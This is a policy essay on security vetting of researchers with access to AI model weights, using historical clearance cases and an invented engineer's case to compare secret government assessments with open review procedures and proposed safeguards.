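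Officials had real grounds to doubt Oppenheimer. He had had Communist friends and relatives, and he admitted lying to wartime security officers about a friend who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. But the government had known most of this for years. Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), testified for Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing. In Caltech Oral Histories' *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)*, DuBridge recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had looked into the charges and found nothing to prevent a clearance. DuBridge called the hearing rigged.

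On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the decision, which means she cancelled it. She found that the commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations, and said that evidence of bias and unfairness had emerged since. Historians had documented the main faults:

- The commission's lawyer went through FBI files with the hearing board before the hearing began, and Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see them.
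- The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss.
- Strauss wanted Oppenheimer out of government, and then voted on his case.
- The commission's general manager changed the emphasis of the charges in his final report to the commissioners, and the defence had no chance to reply.

Gordon's *Energy Secretary Announces Decision To Revoke Security Clearance … Finally Nullified* reports that supporters in Los Alamos had campaigned for years and delivered a packet of documents to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2016. They had plenty of evidence because the government had kept a transcript of the hearing. FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* describes how the Energy Department later declassified all of it. Granholm also had the legal power to act, because her department had inherited the commission's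 functions.

By then Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years. Granholm cancelled the decision because of how the commission had reached it, and nobody held a new hearing on whether he should have kept his clearance.

### Torsten Leander

Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, left a permanent job in 1979 for ten months' work at the Naval Museum in Karlskrona. The museum was open to the public but stood next to a naval base. He started on 20 August. Two weeks later the museum sent him home, and on 25 September the director told him he had failed a security check.

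The navy was willing to accept a milder measure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Leander v. Sweden* (1987) records that the commander did not object to Leander working at the museum if he stayed out of the base. But the director insisted that the post required free movement around the base, so Leander could not have it. A carpenter at a public museum could probably have done much of the work without access to the base.

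The police would not tell Leander what was in his file. Sweden listed 12 safeguards against abuse. The court gave particular weight to the six members of parliament on the police board, any of whom could veto the release of information. All six were present when the board released the information about Leander. In 1987 the court ruled unanimously that Sweden had not violated his right to a private life or to free expression, and by four votes to three that he had an effective remedy. Two of the dissenting judges wanted an independent body that could correct an entry in the register, including one caused by a clerical error or mistaken identity.

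The Swedish government had told the European authorities that Leander exaggerated when he put the number of checks at more than 100,000 a year. Statewatch's *Sweden* (1997) reported that a Swedish commission of inquiry counted more than 120,000 for 1989. That was a later year, but FECL's *Swedish Security Police Accused of Political Policing* (1997) reported that the total had exceeded 100,000 in most years.

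In 1996 Sweden changed its law to let the government release security files for research. Leander's lawyer, Dennis Töllborg, by then a law professor, read the file in October 1997. The security police had first registered Leander in 1970, when he was 19, for selling a magazine that opposed the Vietnam War, FECL reported. Later entries noted that he had belonged to a Marxist party and that his car had been parked outside a radical magazine's annual meeting. The file left out that the party had expelled him before he applied to the museum, which he could have told the police if they had asked.

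On 27 November 1997 the Swedish government stated that it had no grounds to call Leander a security risk, either in 1997 or in 1979, and gave him 400,000 kronor, according to Statewatch's *Sweden*. A week later the MP Bo Könberg asked parliament's constitutional committee to examine whether earlier governments had misled the Strasbourg court (Könberg (1997), in *Granskningsanmälan*).

Leander knew about the adverse finding only because the museum's director had broken the rules by hiring him before the check. If the director had waited, the museum could have turned him down without explanation, and he would have had nothing to take to court.

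### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, also known as Tsien Hsue-shen, came from China to study in the United States and became one of its leading rocket scientists. Day's *A dragon in winter* reports that in the summer of 1950 the FBI accused him of being a Communist because of friendships and social gatherings in the late 1930s, and revoked his clearance.

DuBridge, whose university employed Qian, told Caltech Oral Histories that he had seen a copy of the main evidence, a typed list of people at a meeting with "Tsien" written at the side. Qian told him that he had gone to a few social evenings as a newcomer and did not remember anyone mentioning communism. DuBridge believed him, but also thought that the list was genuine and that some of the others on it were Communists. When Caltech gave Qian an award in 1979, it went further and wrote that nobody had produced any evidence for the allegations (quoted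 in Popular Science's *Take it from history*).

When Qian tried to leave for China, immigration officers detained him and accused him of lying about party membership when he re-entered the country in 1947. After his release he could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. The government finally let him leave for China in September 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called the loss of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to *Early Cold War*. DuBridge remembered that officials had stopped Qian because Kimball himself had remarked that he should not go to China.

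Qian's political allegiance in 1950 is still unclear, and the case does not prove that he was innocent. His later work for China does not show that the FBI was right, because he did it after five years of suspicion and confinement. He might have left anyway, since DuBridge recalled that before the accusation Qian had asked for leave to visit his parents.

Nobody in the American government seems to have reopened the finding. Around 1981 Qian told a friend that he could not collect his Caltech award because he was still under a deportation order. DuBridge wrote to the president's science adviser, who promised to assign someone to the matter and then left office.

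In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency added a new mistake when it told a congressional committee that Qian had worked on the Titan missile and taken the technology to China. Aftergood (2008) pointed out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, a month after Qian left the United States. The committee accepted the claim uncritically. According to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, its 1999 report called Qian a spy, and his supporters replied that the report lacked evidence. Anyone who compared the two dates could have caught the Titan error, but Qian was in Beijing and had no part in the inquiry.

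### What makes a correction possible

Oppenheimer's supporters and Leander could prove their case because the government had kept the papers. A lab should keep the evidence, the person's answer and the reasons for the decision, including the reasons for rejecting milder measures. If an agency holds the evidence, the lab can keep only the recommendation, so the agency should have the same duty.

Old files can also do harm. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights awarded five other Swedes between 3,000 and 7,000 euros each over their security files, according to The Local's *Sweden to compensate for secret police files* (2006). The police had kept a 1969 claim that one of the five had advocated violent resistance to the police at demonstrations. The Council of Europe noted that some of the information had also passed between public bodies. A lab can limit this harm and still keep the papers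 by giving each finding an expiry date. After that date, managers and recruiters could no longer rely on the finding, and the file would go into a sealed archive that only a reviewer could open.

Someone must also have a duty to reopen a case. Granholm had the power to cancel the Oppenheimer decision, as had every energy secretary since 1977, but none of them was required to review it. In a lab, the duty could fall on a named executive outside the security team, who would have to reopen the case when a source proved unreliable, a new document arrived or the finding reached its expiry date. An agency that withdrew its confidence in a source would have to tell every lab that had received a recommendation based on that source, because otherwise the lab would go on enforcing a warning that the agency no longer believed.

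The lab should send the correction to everyone who received the original finding, including other labs and any immigration lawyers or officials, because one body can easily repeat another's mistake, as the Titan claim shows. It should ask the recipients to confirm that they have changed their records, and let the researcher know who the recipients are.

Leander waited 18 years for compensation, and the hydrologist Sherry Chen waited about a decade. Oppenheimer received none. A lab could promise to cover lost pay and legal costs, and to help with a new visa, whenever it reverses a finding because of a mistake, without requiring the person to prove negligence. This would give the lab a financial reason to uphold bad findings, so the person who decides the review should not be responsible for the budget that funds the compensation.

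### The case for caution in reopening

A wrongful refusal can last for years, but there is a strong reason not to reopen cases casually, because an agent who has access to model weights for even an afternoon may copy them and keep the copy permanently. Repeated reviews also give a spy more chances to pass. If a spy had a 20 per cent chance of passing each review, and the reviews were independent, the chance of passing at least one of five reviews would be 67 per cent.

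A sound case can also weaken over time. A source may die or refuse to speak again, and an official who remembers why a payment mattered may retire. A reviewer who demanded live witnesses ten years later might clear someone only because the evidence had disappeared. Each new round of questions could also reveal to the person being vetted what the vetter knows.

A time-limited re-check can meet most of these objections. It could run as follows:

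1. The lab keeps the person away from the sensitive material until the re-check is over.
2. Twelve months after the finding, a reviewer who did not make the original decision opens the whole file. The date is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing about new evidence.
3. The person sends any new facts and answers a standard set of questions.
4. The reviewer looks for errors and changes in circumstances, and has 60 days to decide. Evidence does not lose its value because a source has died, but the reviewer can reject it if it was weak from the start.
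5. If the finding still stands, the reviewer writes down why and sets one more date, perhaps three years later. If it does not, the lab restores access in stages.

A spy does not get a fresh chance at each review, because the reviewer keeps the earlier evidence and needs a reason to depart from it. The workload is also manageable, since the lab with 5,000 staff would have about 15 people to re-check if it acted only when two independent checks agreed.

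The re-check still leaves some risk of clearing a spy, so a lab may reasonably keep the highest grade closed to anyone with an unresolved allegation of theft. An indefinite ban is much harder to defend when the doubt is about a relative's job or an old friendship, since the relative may have retired. When the government holds the evidence, the lab can't run the re-check itself, but it could insist that every recommendation expire after 12 months unless the agency confirms in writing that someone new has read the file.

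## One researcher's case under both procedures

An agency that warns a lab about a researcher is rarely certain that the warning is right, so it needs a procedure that works tolerably well either way. The following case is invented, including the lab and the engineer, Liu Min.

Liu was born in Chengdu in 1991, is a permanent resident of the United States and has worked at the lab in San Francisco for three years. On day 15 she is due to join a team whose members can copy the weights of an unreleased model. The lab has accepted the government's offer to help with vetting, so on day 1 it sends an intelligence agency her name and job history.

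The agency has one relevant report, from a source in Shanghai who saw a list of spring 2024 applicants to a government programme that recruits scientists working abroad. One entry was "Liu Min, AI engineer, California". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that taking part in such a programme is not in itself a crime. Some participants, however, have hidden their ties to Chinese universities. The lab requires staff to declare these ties, and Liu has declared nothing.

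### If the applicant was someone else

Suppose the applicant was a man of the same name who works on robotics in San Diego. The two names have different Chinese characters but look identical in the Latin alphabet, which the agency's database uses. The full report gives his year of birth as 1979, but the database entry leaves it out. A government-held assessment might run like this:

- Day 3: An analyst finds the entry and sees that the profession and the state fit. He could catch the mistake by opening the full report, but he doesn't.
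- Day 8: His supervisor approves the finding after reading his summary. She too could catch the mistake only by opening the full report.
- Day 10: The lab's head of security receives three words, "access not recommended". He asks why, and the agency declines to explain.
- Day 12: Liu's manager tells her that the new team has changed its hiring plans. She has no reason to suspect a security problem.
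- Day 370: The lab puts her forward again. Another analyst finds the old warning and repeats it.

After day 10, the one person who could easily recognise the mistake doesn't know it was made. If Liu gives up and takes a job abroad, the country loses her skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* warns of this danger when researchers are excluded over their affiliations. Meanwhile the real applicant keeps his job in San Diego, because the agency has attached the report to the wrong person. According to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026), experts have warned that the Pentagon's planned AI checks on professors' ties to China could similarly hide real espionage if humans do not make the final judgement.

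In a real case, weak evidence reached the employer of Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer whom a judge acquitted in 2021. An FBI agent received a tip that Hu might belong to China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme. He searched Google, found a Chinese news release and a flier with Hu's photograph, and used Google Translate for a "rough translation", The Straits Times reported. Axios' *FBI China spy probe faces backlash* (2021) reports that he then told Hu's superiors, based on a translated web page, that Hu had ties to the Chinese military. A university administrator testified that agents had told her they suspected Hu was a spy, according to WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station.

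The agent described his methods under cross-examination in 2021. By then the university had dismissed Hu, a Canadian citizen, because he could not renew his permission to work after his arrest, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

An open procedure gives Liu a chance to catch the mistake herself:

- Day 8: The analyst has to write a gist for Liu to read, so he opens the full report. He might notice the year of birth at this point, but suppose he misses it.
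- Day 10: The lab receives the gist: "In the first half of 2024 you applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits scientists working abroad." It puts her move on hold.
- Day 11: Liu reads the gist. She has seven days to reply.
- Day 14: She denies applying, and gives her date of birth and her name in Chinese characters. She adds that she often gets email meant for a robotics engineer in San Diego.
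- Day 18: An independent reviewer with a security clearance opens the full report, sees the year 1979 and overturns the finding.
- Day 19: The agency removes the report from her record. She joins the team the next day, five days late.

Her denial succeeded because she supplied facts the reviewer could check. A denial alone would have been weak evidence, because a guilty person would also have denied the allegation. If the report had given no year of birth, and four engineers in California had fitted it equally well, the chance that it was about her would have been 25 per cent. That is high enough to justify keeping her away from the weights while the agency asks its source for more information, but too low to support a finding that she hid something.

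The gist also has a drawback in this version, because it tells an innocent woman about someone else's application, and she can guess whose it was. If she mentions it to him, he learns what the US government knows. The agency could avoid this by asking every candidate on day 1 for their date of birth and their name in its original script, and by never matching a report to a candidate by name and profession alone. This check reveals nothing about the source and works just as well in a government-held assessment.

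Figures from the terrorist watch list suggest how often a complaint can lead to a change. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) covers 289 inquiries made between December 2021 and September 2023 by US citizens, nationals and permanent residents who were on the list or had been confused with someone on it. Twenty-one were cases of mistaken identity. Officials removed another 88 people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive category and changed nothing for 171. Some removals may reflect new circumstances rather than an original mistake. These people also had a reason to complain, such as extra screening at an airport, while Liu has only her manager's story about hiring plans.

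### If the applicant was Liu Min

Now suppose the report is about her. The programme accepted her application, and she has been copying her current team's notes on training methods to a personal cloud account. Neither the lab nor the agency knows about the copying.

The government-held assessment keeps her away from the weights and gives her no direct clue about the source. But the lab has no reason to examine her existing work, so the copying continues. Because she has something to hide, she might also wonder who reported her when the post is withdrawn on day 12, three days before she expected to start. An innocent engineer would probably believe the story about hiring plans.

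Silence is more useful if the agency passes the case to the FBI. Investigators could ask the lab to leave Liu in her present job while they watch the account and find out who receives the files. A gist would ruin that investigation, so notice would have to wait.

Without such an investigation, the danger of giving Liu notice depends on what she can still access when she receives it. If she is logged in at her desk, she can copy more files, wipe her laptop and warn the programme that someone has seen its list.

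In February 2025, a Washington software company that hosted federal data discovered that Sohaib Akhter had a felony conviction, and dismissed him and his twin brother Muneeb during an online meeting. Over the next few hours the brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges in May 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025), prosecutors alleged that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs about a minute after deleting one database. American employers often close people's accounts before telling them they have lost their jobs, as Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) points out.

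Google questioned Linwei Ding, the engineer later convicted of stealing its AI secrets, while he still had access. In December 2023 he told its investigators that he had kept no confidential information, and signed an affidavit about deleting company material, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese company. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop and found his uploads in its network records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing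 AI trade secrets* (2024).

Google could still find the uploads because it held the records itself. Liu's lab should therefore secure its records before it gives her the gist:

1. On the evening of day 10, it copies her activity logs, work email and the data on her work laptop.
2. At nine the next morning, it closes her accounts and collects her laptop and badge.
3. Ten minutes later, it gives her the gist and tells her that she will stay on full pay until the reviewer decides.

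Liu can no longer take anything from the lab or destroy its copies, but she can still empty her personal cloud account, wipe her phone and call Shanghai. The FBI could secure the account and the phone with a warrant if it acted before the lab gave notice. The lab cannot prevent the call, so the source's safety depends on the wording of the gist. Liu's gist names no city and covers six months, but it may still reveal too much if only three clerks handled applications from California.

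Liu replies that she applied out of curiosity and heard nothing more. The reviewer asks the lab to search the logs, which show the uploads. On day 24 the lab dismisses her for copying files, relying on its own evidence, which it could produce in court.

The reviewer should be careful even with the lab's own records. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was there when he was in China.

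Because the lab doesn't know on day 11 whether the report is about Liu, it would have to suspend her even if she were innocent. If the report turned out to be about someone else, she would have lost about nine days of work and might face gossip. The lab could reduce the gossip by making a pause routine for everyone who moves to the weights team, closing their old accounts and opening new ones only when vetting is complete. Colleagues would then learn little from a few days' absence.

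### How the two procedures compare

| Test | Government-held assessment | Open procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Liu hears only a story about hiring plans | She learns of the finding on day 11 |
| Reasons | Neither she nor the lab gets any | She gets a gist of what she is supposed to have done |
| Chance to answer | None | Seven days, before the finding becomes final |
| Independent decision-maker | The agency checks its own work | A reviewer from outside the lab and the agency decides |
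| Later correction | Depends on an official deciding to reopen the file | The reviewer corrects the mistake on day 18, and the record shows why |
| Equal treatment | Nobody outside the agency can compare similar cases | A reviewer can compare them, but may still apply a biased rule |
| Protection of sources | Strong, though a refusal can alert a real recruit | Weaker, and dependent on the wording of the gist |
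| Speed | 10 days | 19 days if the report is wrong, 24 if it is right |
| Ease of bias audit | Hard, because the agency has the grounds and the lab has the outcomes | Easier, because one file contains the gist, the reply and the outcome |
| Exposure to political misuse | High, because an official can block a critic without giving a reason | Lower, because the official has to put a specific allegation to a reviewer |

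The government-held assessment protects sources better, which matters most when a person's life depends on secrecy and much less when the evidence is a public web page, as in Hu's case. It is also faster, but speed matters less because an innocent Liu would stay on full pay and lose only about nine days of work. Agencies may also be able to shorten their own part. A Pentagon official told DiMolfetta that AI could cut some stages of vetting from months to hours, and an agency that saved that much time could give the researcher a week to reply.

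Political misuse is still possible under an open procedure. If the White House can dismiss the reviewer or cancel the reviewer's clearance, it can keep replacing reviewers until one gives the answer it wants. But an official would at least have to invent an allegation specific enough for Liu to answer, and leave a written record of it.

### A combined procedure

A lab that accepts government recommendations can give the researcher a way to respond even if the agency keeps the evidence. Doing so requires seven safeguards, some of which depend on people outside the lab.

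| Safeguard | What it requires | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Each adverse recommendation names the rule it relies on | The lab for its own decisions; the government for the agency's |
| Minimum gist | The researcher learns the alleged conduct, the rough period and the kind of organisation involved | The government; Congress to make it compulsory |
| Cleared reviewer | Someone independent of the lab and the agency reads the full report and the reply | The government to grant clearance and access; Congress to protect the reviewer |
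| Deadlines | 10 days for the agency, 7 for the researcher and 7 for the reviewer, with one extension of up to 30 days | The lab for its own steps; the government for the agency's |
| Interim access limits | The lab secures its records and closes access before it gives notice, and keeps paying the researcher | The lab alone |
| Expiry date | The recommendation lapses after 12 months unless someone new reads the file and confirms it | The lab can stop relying on it; the government must update its own records |
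| Published counts | Yearly totals of referrals, adverse recommendations, replies and reversals | The lab, if its agreement with the agency allows; Congress for totals across all labs |

The lab could put its criteria in a technology control plan, a document companies use to set out who may see export-controlled technology and on what conditions. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel recommend such plans for AI labs. One rule might be that an undeclared application to a foreign recruitment programme counts against a researcher. Another should be that a shared name and profession are not enough to identify someone.

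**Minimum gist.** The Transportation Security Administration already does something similar. According to GAO, when it refuses a transport worker a credential, it may send a letter summarising the adverse information without confirming whether the worker is on the watch list. An agency that cannot safely give even a summary like this could instead use a 30-day temporary warning, approved by its head and checked by the reviewer.

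A retired judge with a fixed term would suit the role of cleared reviewer. Several labs could fund the reviewer jointly, so that no single lab could drop one who ruled against it. The White House memorandum on vetting does not specify the form of help, so an agency could agree to such a reviewer without a new law. But a later official could cancel the agreement just as easily. Only Congress could give the reviewer lasting protection, and a president might argue that even Congress cannot control who sees secrets.

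**Deadlines.** Between December 2021 and September 2023, nine people asked why they were on the no-fly list, and eight of their cases were still open at the end of that period. GAO has urged the agencies involved to agree on overall time limits. Under the combined procedure, if the agency missed its deadline, including any extension, the recommendation would lapse and the lab would decide based on its own evidence.

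The largest labs have the staff to handle interim access limits. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Smaller labs could share an outside team, though its reports might then fall under the consumer-report laws.

An expired recommendation should not count as proof of innocence. The Heritage Foundation's *Correcting False Positives* warned that terrorists might use a process for clearing names to get themselves "clean". The lab should record the recommendation as expired, and the agency should reread the original report if the person applies for another sensitive post.

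The government may object to a lab publishing even total counts. GAO left the number and makeup of US persons on the watch list out of its public report because agencies considered that information sensitive. A lab should therefore agree with the agency on what it may publish before it accepts the first recommendation, while it can still refuse the agency's help.

If the government rejects all of this, the lab can still decide that a recommendation without a gist will limit access for only 30 days, unless the lab finds its own evidence. An innocent Liu would then join the team on day 40. A guilty Liu might join too, a serious risk when the post gives access to model weights, so the lab would have to use those 30 days to search her logs, where it would find the uploads. If she had only applied to the programme and copied nothing, the lab would probably find nothing, and the agency would have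 to decide whether keeping its gist secret was worth letting her join.
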